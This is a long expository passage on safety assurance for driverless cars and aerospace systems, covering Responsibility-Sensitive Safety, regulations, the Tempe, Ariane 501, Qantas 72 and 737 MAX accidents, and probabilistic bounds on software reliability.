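The Machinery Regulation excludes motor vehicles, which have their own approval rules. A driverless car is harder to make safe than a robot arm because it can't make the road safe by stopping whenever something comes near. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by other cars on a motorway. If one of them swerves into it, the car in the middle can do nothing. The researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, therefore set out to prove only that their car would never cause a collision. They called the model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

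The simplest case is a car following another along a single lane. The minimum safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if this comes out negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During the response time the rear car may still be accelerating, at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front.

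Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m before it brakes and 55.1 m while braking, and the front car covers 25 m before it stops. The safe distance is therefore about 40.4 m, or two seconds' driving.

The proof is by induction over time. The rear car starts at a safe distance. If the distance shrinks to d, the rear car must make the "proper response", which is to brake at b or harder once the response time is over. By the definition of d, it will then either regain a safe distance or stop without touching the car in front. It may not set off again until the distance is safe, so the same argument then applies again. With several cars nearby, the software computes the response to each one separately and applies the strictest. This works because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose rules that never conflict.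 If they had also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it might have had to brake and accelerate at the same time.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes each RSS rule as a condition that the car can check immediately, paired with a response that keeps the car safe from then on. In run-time assurance terms, these are a monitor and a recovery function, much as in Simplex.

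The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. If it braked at 10 m/s², it would stop in 20 m instead of 25 m, and the rear car would hit it at about 6 m/s (23 km/h). Assuming that the front car might stop instantly would increase the safe distance to 65.4 m, and in dense traffic other drivers would keep moving into the gap. RSS also covers only driving decisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing separately, through redundant sensors and statistical tests, because a car that fails to detect the vehicle in front never applies the formula to it.

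### Assumptions that somebody has to choose

In 2022 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published IEEE 2846, which lists the assumptions that a safety model for automated driving must make about other road users in common situations. These include how hard the car in front may brake (B), how fast a pedestrian may move and how long another driver may take to react. The standard does not set the values. A developer who uses RSS or a rival model must include B, but can comply with a value of 6, 8 or 10 m/s².

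A critic could fairly object that such assumptions are negotiated rather than measured, and that the theorem makes a policy choice look like engineering. Physics does not determine how much bad driving a car should be ready for. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a related point about RSS, whose line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. The model also assigns shares of responsibility. When two cars meet head-on in one lane, both have to brake, but the one going the wrong way should brake harder.

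The developers largely accept this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked for regulation to set the parameters, because they determine what every driver may expect of others. Human drivers already rely on such expectations, and courts spell them out after accidents when they apply the duty to take reasonable care. Writing down a value for B at least lets people argue about it before an accident. The robot standard's 1.6 m/s is likewise a convention about how people walk, since they can move faster.

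Regulators have in fact written assumptions of this sort into law. Regulation 157 of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways. If a slower car cuts in, the automated car has to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is longer than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the speed at which the gap is closing. The rule also assumes that the other car keeps its speed and that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 s, or 11.8 m. If the other car cuts in closer than that, the regulation does not demand that the automated car avoid it.

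The reply is convincing about legitimacy but leaves the question of safety open. A public authority can decide that a car need not expect braking above 8 m/s², and a car that meets this standard may be blameless when it hits somebody, but its passengers will still be hurt. Developers can measure how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s², and a regulator needs that frequency to know how much harm its choice of B will allow.

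### The collision in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 m away and travelling at about 70 km/h. The software changed its classification of her several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier positions each time, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to prevent hard braking for false alarms, so the car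 sounded an alert and began to slow down 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

Several independent checks might have helped, but Uber had removed or weakened them:

- The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the event. The system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.
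- Uber had originally put two employees in each test car, but some months earlier it had reduced this to one.
- The remaining operator was looking at a phone. Uber's own supervision of its operators was too weak to detect this habit.

The safety of the arrangement thus depended on the single assumption that a person with almost nothing to do would keep watching the road. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It also criticised Arizona's lack of oversight.

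An RSS proof about the planner would not have prevented this, because the planner had no correct prediction of Herzberg's path. The Volvo system could have helped because it used its own sensors and did not need Uber's classification, although the evidence for this is Volvo's own simulation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that perception software report its uncertainty and output "unknown" when it cannot identify something. That helps only if the rest of the car responds cautiously to "unknown", whereas Uber's software treated an object it had labelled "other" as stationary.

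### UL 4600 and safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, requires the developer of an autonomous vehicle to produce a safety case but does not prescribe a design or a number of test miles. It lists many hazards and topics that the case has to address, much as the FDA does for infusion pumps, and it requires an independent assessment.

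The safety case must also include safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim in the case. Suppose a developer who uses RSS claims that cars in front brake harder than 8 m/s² less than once per million kilometres. If the fleet then records 30 such events in 10 million kilometres, where the claim allows fewer than 10, the claim is false even if the fleet has had no collision. The developer has to revise the value of B or the argument. A count of crashes would have shown the problem much later. For the Tempe car, a suitable indicator would have been how often operators looked away from the road.

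The indicators work only for claims that somebody has written down, and an average can conceal a local problem. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, therefore divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keep separate evidence for each. In their method, the remaining uncertainty after n observations is

u = W / (n + W)

where W is usually the number of possible outcomes, here two (success or failure). After 998 observations in dry daylight, u is 0.002. After only eight in heavy rain, it is still 0.2. Pooling all 1,006 would give about 0.002 and hide how little the developer knows about rain. Herd and colleagues tried the method on a network that detects people and other objects in road scenes, and found weak spots and gaps in the data that a single failure rate masked. They also remark that complete statistical evidence for an entire vehicle is typically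 neither available nor required, so safety cases fill the gaps with qualitative reasoning.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) describe a self-parking car that, as it drives, continuously checks light, fog, rain and speed against the conditions for which its developers approved it. They refine the limits automatically from simulation results, but a person should review them, because a monitor that enforced the limits in their printed example would give odd protection. One rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h. Another, for the same light and fog, allows speeds above about 57 km/h in rain of up to 1.84 cm per hour, which they class as heavy.

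### Rules for automated vehicles in 2026

UNECE is moving from rules for single functions to rules based on safety cases. Regulation 157 applies only to lane keeping on motorways. In January 2026, the working party on automated vehicles adopted a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it to the parent forum for a vote in June. The draft requires the manufacturer to present a safety case, pass an audit of its safety management, and monitor its vehicles in service and report on them.

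The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They combine tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and analysis, and require the manufacturer to report safety-related events after approval. The original version allowed only 1,500 vehicles of each type per year.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the general standard that automated vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also lets the authorities investigate vehicles in service and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The detailed rules are still to come, since the government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026. In a code of practice, the government already asks trial organisers for a safety case.

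In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which do not require a safety case for automated driving. In January 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would review a company's safety case and safety management. The main federal requirement to monitor vehicles in service is a 2021 order, amended in 2025, that makes companies report certain crashes. It would not reveal that a fleet's assumptions about other drivers were often wrong if those errors had not yet caused a reportable crash.

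## Accidents in which an assumption or a check failed

On the Cambrian Coast line and in Tempe, the safety arrangements relied on people to notice what the machines had missed, and the people did not. Official investigations of three aerospace accidents describe in more detail how conditional safety arguments can fail. Nobody had formally proved that the systems involved were safe, but in each case engineers had argued, as in a conditional proof, that the system was safe provided that certain things were true.

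### Ariane 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's motion and orientation. The rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Their design came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

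The software converted the horizontal bias, a value that depends on the rocket's horizontal speed, from a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer. A value above the 16-bit limit of 32,767 would cause a processor error. The designers could protect a conversion with extra code, but they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They analysed every operation that could cause such an error, found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or far below its maximum.

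The argument was valid for Ariane 4, which could not gain enough horizontal speed in its first 40 seconds to cause an overflow. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. Suppose the horizontal bias peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4, less than a third of the limit. If it rose in proportion to speed, it would have reached 50,000 on Ariane 5 and exceeded the limit.

The calculation had no purpose during flight, because it belonged to a function that aligns the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, this function ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart it without a new alignment, which takes at least 45 minutes. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the developers kept it because they saw no reason to change software that worked. The overflow happened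 about ten seconds before the function would have switched off.

Nobody rechecked the assumption for Ariane 5, partly because the project's partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so the supplier was not told to test against it. The source code contained no justification for leaving three variables unprotected, and the Board concluded that the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The unit's specification also did not list the restrictions on its use. The Board thought that such a list should be mandatory for critical equipment. Railway application conditions and DO-333's rule on assumptions serve the same purpose as such a list.

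A realistic test would also have exposed the problem. The engineers had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they regarded the units as already qualified. After the accident, the unit's software failed in the same way when investigators ran it with the trajectory from the flight.

The processor detected the overflow, so in a sense the runtime check worked, but the specified response caused the damage. A unit that detected any such error had to report it, store the details and shut down its processor. This makes sense for a random hardware fault, because the other unit will probably still be working. But the standby unit ran the same software and measured the same motion, so it had already shut down, about 0.05 seconds before the active one. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which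 the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the resulting aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

Both units were still healthy when they shut down. The Board recommended that sensors always keep sending their best estimate. That would have done no harm here, because the flight did not depend on the alignment function's result.

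No outside regulator appears in the Board's account. The project relied on reviews by the partners and some external experts, and the Board named these reviews as a contributory factor. It asked for reviewers from outside the project who would consider "the substance of arguments" instead of confirming that somebody had carried out each verification.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched down while cruising at 37,000 ft. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), explains how a filter meant to block faulty data let some of it through.

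The data concerned the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the A330's flight computers push the nose down to prevent a stall. Three units each supplied a value for the angle, and the computers read all three every 40 milliseconds. They normally used the average of units 1 and 2 rather than the median (the middle value) of all three, because sensors 2 and 3 were on the same side of the fuselage. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong, and the median would then be wrong even if sensor 1 was correct.

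The median still served as a check:

- If a unit's value differed too much from the median for more than one second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- If unit 1 or 2 differed too much even briefly, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
- At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the current average for one reading, without comparing it with the median and without the usual limit on how fast the value could change.

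A single short spike therefore had no effect, because it was over before the computers looked again. Further spikes during the 1.2 seconds had no effect either. But a spike that was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended went straight into the calculation. Airbus reconstructed the first pitch-down in a simulation. Unit 1 produced one spike and then, 1.2 seconds later, a second one of 50.6°, while unit 2 gave the true angle of 2.3°. The computers averaged the two:

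(50.6° + 2.3°) / 2 ≈ 26°

This activated two protections, one commanding 4° of elevator movement and the other 6°. The aircraft pitched to 8.4° nose down. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, but the computers did not respond for about two seconds. The flight recorder measured −0.8 g near the middle of the aircraft, so loose objects and people fell towards the ceiling almost as fast as they would normally fall to the floor. The aircraft lost 690 ft (210 m) before it returned to its altitude, and less than three minutes later it pitched down again, less severely. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

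The computers' self-checks could not correct the error. Each computer had two channels that compared results, and different teams had written the channels' software from the same specification. This protects against programming mistakes, but both channels applied the same flawed rule. Their results differed slightly because they sampled the data at slightly different times, and this difference stopped the first computer from controlling the elevators. Control then passed to another computer, which used the same rule and commanded the second pitch-down.

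Airbus had added the 1.2-second rule late in development. The first version of the filter came from the smaller A320. On a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were briefly wrong and the filter rejected the correct sensor 1, so Airbus redesigned the filter. In the safety assessment of the new version, the engineers recognized that a falsely high angle could cause a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract. They identified only one way this could happen, with two units wrong at the same time, and calculated a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. They also considered spikes from a single unit but concluded that the filter could handle them.

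Their conclusion depended on spikes being rare. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen very few on any one flight. The manufacturer's analysis of how the unit could fail did not include repeated undetected spikes. On Flight 72, the unit probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another repeatedly. The ATSB could not determine what triggered this fault, which had occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation.

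The French civil aviation authority certified the aircraft, but it probably never discussed the redesigned filter with Airbus. EASA told the investigators that an authority would not normally look closely at such a change, and that manufacturers generally presented only the final design.

The aircraft still met the regulator's standard in one respect. The ATSB classified the effect as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic", and the rules allowed a hazardous failure between once in 10⁷ and once in 10⁹ flight hours. One event in 28 million hours is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within that range but well above Airbus's own target of 10⁻⁹. A single event is a weak basis for estimating a rate, but this case shows that an aircraft can meet a numerical safety requirement while its software contains a mistake that will recur whenever the same inputs do. Airbus has since redesigned the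 filter, and the unit's manufacturer agreed to improve its self-test.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false angle-of-attack readings.

Boeing added MCAS because the 737 MAX's larger engines tended to raise the nose when the angle of attack was already high. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS acted when either of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors gave a high reading, so a steady wrong reading from one sensor was enough to trigger it. On the A330, one unit had to produce two spikes at exactly the right interval. The 737 MAX's left sensor read about 20° higher than the right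 one on the Lion Air flight and 59° higher on the Ethiopian flight.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail, for up to about ten seconds. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS acted more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered it each time, though not fully at the end.

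Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It argued that pilots would notice the movement, counter it with the normal controls and, if it continued, follow an existing emergency procedure to switch off the stabiliser's electric motor. On that basis Boeing rated the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The assumption about pilots also helped to justify relying on one sensor. Under the FAA's fail-safe principle, no single failure may have a catastrophic effect, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design in which one bad sensor could trigger MCAS.

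Part of this assumption came from the FAA. Its guide to flight testing said that a pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve the forces on the controls after a failure, and Boeing assumed this for all its aircraft. But the FAA let manufacturers assume a correct response partly on the condition that they had designed the warnings to minimise crew errors. Boeing had not examined how all the warnings from a failed sensor would affect a crew.

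Boeing checked the assumption in a flight simulator, but under easier conditions than the real failure would create. Its engineers moved the stabiliser directly and observed how pilots responded. They did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have shaken the captain's control column to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. On the accident flights, the crews had to work out which of these warnings mattered most while MCAS pushed the nose down.

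The evidence supports the claim that some crews could manage the failure, but Boeing's argument depended on nearly every crew managing it immediately. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely. That crew used the cutoff switches only after several activations, and the captain turned the motor back on once before leaving it off. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches too, after the second activation. By then the aircraft was out of balance and needed constant force on the controls, and shortly before it crashed the motor was running again.

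Boeing's safety analysis gave the FAA little reason to question the assumption. The analysis that the NTSB reviewed did not mention the extra warnings, so a regulator could not have learned from it that the simulator tests had left them out. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* made the more serious criticism that Boeing had withheld information from the FAA. This included the fact that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds.

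### Changes to American rules

The FAA first tried to make the assumption true. In November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, it ordered airlines to describe in the flight manual what a faulty sensor could do, and to tell pilots to use the cutoff switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian crash happened four months later.

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. When manufacturers assumed that pilots would respond promptly and correctly to a failure, the NTSB wanted them to consider every warning that might accompany it, and to change the design, procedures or training if that response was doubtful. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots, to reconsider the assumptions its guidance already allowed, and to require displays that direct a crew to the most urgent action. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between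 the assumptions used in certification and what the crews had experienced.

According to the ATSB, a 1996 industry guideline, ARP4754, already advised aircraft developers to state their assumptions explicitly, communicate them and support them with data. But the guideline was only advisory, and separate FAA guidance had approved the assumption about pilots.

Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees, as Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, explains. In December 2020 it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The United States Code's *Title 49* now requires applicants for large aircraft to disclose to the FAA:

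- how any system works, and how it can fail, if it can operate critical controls or change the flight path without a command from the crew;
- any handling quality that would break the rules without software to correct it;
- any failure that they expect to have hazardous or catastrophic effects;
- the safety assessments for these automatic systems, and for any other part whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

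The first item is especially important because it applies regardless of how the manufacturer rates the hazard. Boeing had rated a false MCAS activation as "major", so a duty to disclose only hazardous and catastrophic failures would not have covered that failure.

Applicants must also report later discoveries and design changes that would materially alter what they have told the FAA. This addresses another weakness in the history of MCAS. Boeing extended the system to lower speeds in 2016 and kept the same hazard rating after further simulator tests. Flight manuals must now include a description of automatic systems like MCAS and instructions for when they fail. A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the price of an airliner. The FAA must also review each application for a new large aircraft with a team that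 includes specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines.

Disclosing an assumption does not show that it is true. The Act addresses this separately by directing the FAA to require safety assessments that consider realistic pilot response times, and to make manufacturers provide the data and assumptions behind them. How well this works will depend on how the tests are done, since even a precisely measured response time could be much too short if the pilots were in a quiet simulator and expected a failure.

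### What a proof would have caught

Supporters of formal methods can reply that nobody had proved any of these systems safe, so the accidents are not evidence against proof. They are right that no proof tool or theorem failed. But a proof could have succeeded in all three cases if its authors had made the same assumptions as the engineers did:

| Accident | Property to prove | The proof succeeds if | The proof fails if |
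|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501 | The conversion never overflows | The rocket follows Ariane 4's trajectory | It follows Ariane 5's trajectory |
| Qantas 72 | One faulty unit cannot cause a pitch-down | Spikes are always isolated | A unit may send any sequence of values |
| 737 MAX | A false MCAS activation leaves the aircraft under control | Pilots respond correctly at once | Pilots may respond late or use the wrong procedure |

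Ariane 5 is the accident that best supports the use of proof. An abstract interpretation tool, used as Airbus now uses Astrée, would have needed a range for the horizontal speed. Without one, the tool would have warned of a possible overflow, and someone would have had to find out Ariane 5's maximum horizontal speed. If an engineer had copied the range from Ariane 4, the tool would have reported no problem. A proof that the code met its specification would not have prevented the shutdown either, because the specification required it. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) therefore treats the loss as a case study in system engineering.

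For Qantas 72, which property is proved matters as much as the assumption. The software did what its designers had specified, so a proof that the code matched its specification, like Airbus's unit proofs, would have succeeded despite the faulty rule. Airbus had written the requirements in a formal notation and generated its simulations from them, but nobody used that notation to prove that a single air data unit could not cause a pitch-down.

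A model checker could have attempted this. The 1.2-second wait lasts only 30 readings, so the filter is small enough to explore. A model would have produced the two-spike sequence if it let the unit send any values, but not if it included only the failures on the manufacturer's list. The ATSB notes that research projects on automated safety analysis had mostly covered simple, permanent faults, with less work on intermittent ones.

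A proof would have helped least with the 737 MAX. It could easily have shown that one bad sensor was enough to trigger MCAS, but the system was designed to work that way. The disputed premise was about pilots, and only experiments with pilots could test it. A runtime monitor would have been more useful. It could have compared the two sensors, like the two gauges on the tank, and turned MCAS off when they differed by 20°. The aircraft would then have handled worse at high angles of attack, but that is much less dangerous than MCAS repeatedly pushing the nose down.

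## How much confidence a proof and a monitor give together

Airbus calculated that a fault would wrongly pitch an A330 down less than once in 10⁹ flight hours, but the calculation left out the fault that pitched Qantas Flight 72 down. Manufacturers produce such figures because regulators limit how often each kind of failure may occur. Rushby explains the limit for catastrophic failures using a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures, and none of these should happen in the life of the fleet, then each failure may have a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

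### What testing can establish

Suppose a safety system fails on a fraction p of its demands, the occasions when it has to act. The probability that it passes n random tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Once this falls to 5%, n successes give 95% confidence that the true failure probability is below p. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

n ≈ 3/p

Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and engineers have tested a nuclear reactor's protection system this way. A claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

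Testing many copies at once still takes too long. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. The average wait for a failure would be 1.14 million years with one copy, 114,000 years with ten and 114 years with 10,000.

An assessor could instead start with a belief about the system and update it as evidence arrives. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this hardly changes the result. An assessor who begins with no opinion and sees t hours without a failure should expect an even chance of another t hours without one, so claiming an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours requires 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing. In another of their examples, an assessor who wants to claim an even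 chance of surviving a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must already believe nearly that much before testing starts.

Finding and repairing faults improves reliability less and less over time, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one project that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly 12 times as much testing raised the mean time to failure less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so tests run before the repair are weaker evidence about the repaired system.

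These calculations also assume that the tests match real use and that the testers recognise wrong answers. Herd and colleagues found that a single failure probability can hide the situations in which a learned component performs badly.

### From correct software to a low failure rate

Tests cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour, so aviation rules call for evidence that the software is correct. It is not obvious how such evidence relates to a failure rate. Under DO-178B, Level B software had to meet eight more objectives than Level C, and the failures that the two levels guard against have limits of roughly 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ per hour. It is unclear why meeting eight more objectives should make failures a hundred times rarer.

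Rushby's answer uses an idea from Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability. Evidence of correctness raises the probability that the software is perfect, which means that it will never fail however long it runs. Perfect software cannot contribute to the failure rate, so

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect) ≤ P(imperfect)

Perfection requires more than correctness. The A330's filter was correct but not perfect, because its specification was wrong.

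A particular program either is or isn't perfect, but the probability that it is perfect can mean the share of perfect programs among all those that similar teams might have written for the same job with the same methods. It can also mean an assessor's degree of belief that the program is perfect.

### A bound for a conditional proof

A valid conditional proof rules out harm as long as its assumptions hold. Harm can therefore occur only if an assumption fails and the monitor and recovery function do not deal with it in time, or if the proof, the specification or the model is wrong in a way that matters. The probability of harm is at most

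P(an assumption fails) × P(not caught in time, given that it fails) + P(the proof, specification or model is wrong)

Each additional assumption adds its own product to the bound. The bound holds even if the events aren't independent, because the probability that at least one of them happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

With invented figures, the calculation for the water tank might look like this:

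| What goes wrong | Probability | Chance that nothing catches it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve takes longer than 1 second | 10⁻³ per filling | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ per filling |
| The only sensor is off by more than 2 cm | 10⁻⁴ per filling | 1 | 10⁻⁴ per filling |
| The proof, specification or model is wrong | 10⁻³ | 1 | 10⁻³ in total |

For a single filling, the bound is about 1.1 × 10⁻³, nearly all from the proof. But the valve and the sensor can fail at every filling, whereas the proof is either right or wrong from the start. Over 1,000 fillings, the valve and sensor contribute 0.11 and the proof still contributes 0.001. The owner of this tank should therefore buy a second gauge before paying for a better proof. If the gauge caught 99% of the sensor's errors, the bound for 1,000 fillings would fall from 0.111 to 0.012.

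The words "given that it fails" matter because a backup valve that sticks once in 100 ordinary tests may stick much more often when silt has already slowed the main valve. On Ariane 501, the standby unit was identical to the active unit, so it was certain to fail in the situation that made the active unit fail.

### Why failure probabilities do not simply multiply

If two teams separately write programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands, both programs will fail on the same demand once in a million only if their failures are independent. Supporters of multi-version programming hoped to achieve such low joint failure rates by running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the failures are independent.

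Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately from the same specification, which the researchers had revised based on an earlier experiment. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

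Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. At these failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 cases, ten times as many, and in two of those cases eight programs failed. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and students at both universities made them. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot one of the two possibilities.

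Most of the programmers had less than a year of professional experience, and no program was much longer than 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson point out that their most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the shared mistakes. They limit the result to this one application, and conclude only that using multiple versions may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently.

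Programs written by separate teams can have correlated failures even if the teams never communicate, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 10% of demands are hard, and each of two programs fails on 1% of the hard ones and on none of the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all demands. If failures were independent, both programs would fail on the same demand with probability 10⁻⁶, but the actual probability is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵.

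Butler and Finelli add that an experiment can refute independence but cannot confirm it at the failure rates that matter for aircraft. Suppose two versions each fail once in 10⁵ hours and fail together once in 10⁷ hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. The testers might then assume independence and claim a joint failure rate of once in 10¹⁰ hours, a thousandth of the true rate.

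### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which two small probabilities can be multiplied. The work grew out of Littlewood's involvement with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it had no faults. Its target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The backup uses no software and is simple enough that it might have no design faults.

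Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The argument, which leaves out worn or broken hardware, has four steps:

1. If B is perfect, the reactor shuts down whatever A does.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails whenever A fails.
3. Both channels can therefore fail only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
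4. When p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the probability that A fails on this demand, so the two probabilities multiply.

The result is

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

If A fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶.

This requires a weaker assumption than independent failures, because imperfection is a permanent property of B, whereas a failure happens on a particular demand. A hard demand makes both A and an imperfect B more likely to fail, but it cannot make a perfect B imperfect. The second step already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so correlation between their failures cannot raise the result above the bound.

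In return, the assessor has to believe there is a 99% chance that B will never fail. If B certainly has a fault, even one that causes a failure only once in a million demands, p_B is 1 and the bound gives no credit for B. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax this requirement to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that it makes no practical difference.

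A further difficulty is that nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and the same discovery can change an assessor's beliefs about both. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood the requirements, B's designers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance, C, for anything that could defeat both channels:

P(both fail) ≤ C + P_A × P_B

The capital letters stand for the assessor's best estimates. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which is also the limit British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes of failure. This raises the bound in the example from 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and C accounts for more than nine-tenths of the new bound.

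Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, asked what an assessor can claim without assuming anything about how the two beliefs are connected. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that p_B is below 10⁻². In the worst case, there is a 5% chance that the assessor is wrong about both at once, and that A always fails and B is imperfect. The bound is therefore about 0.05, rather than 10⁻⁷, the product of the two figures.

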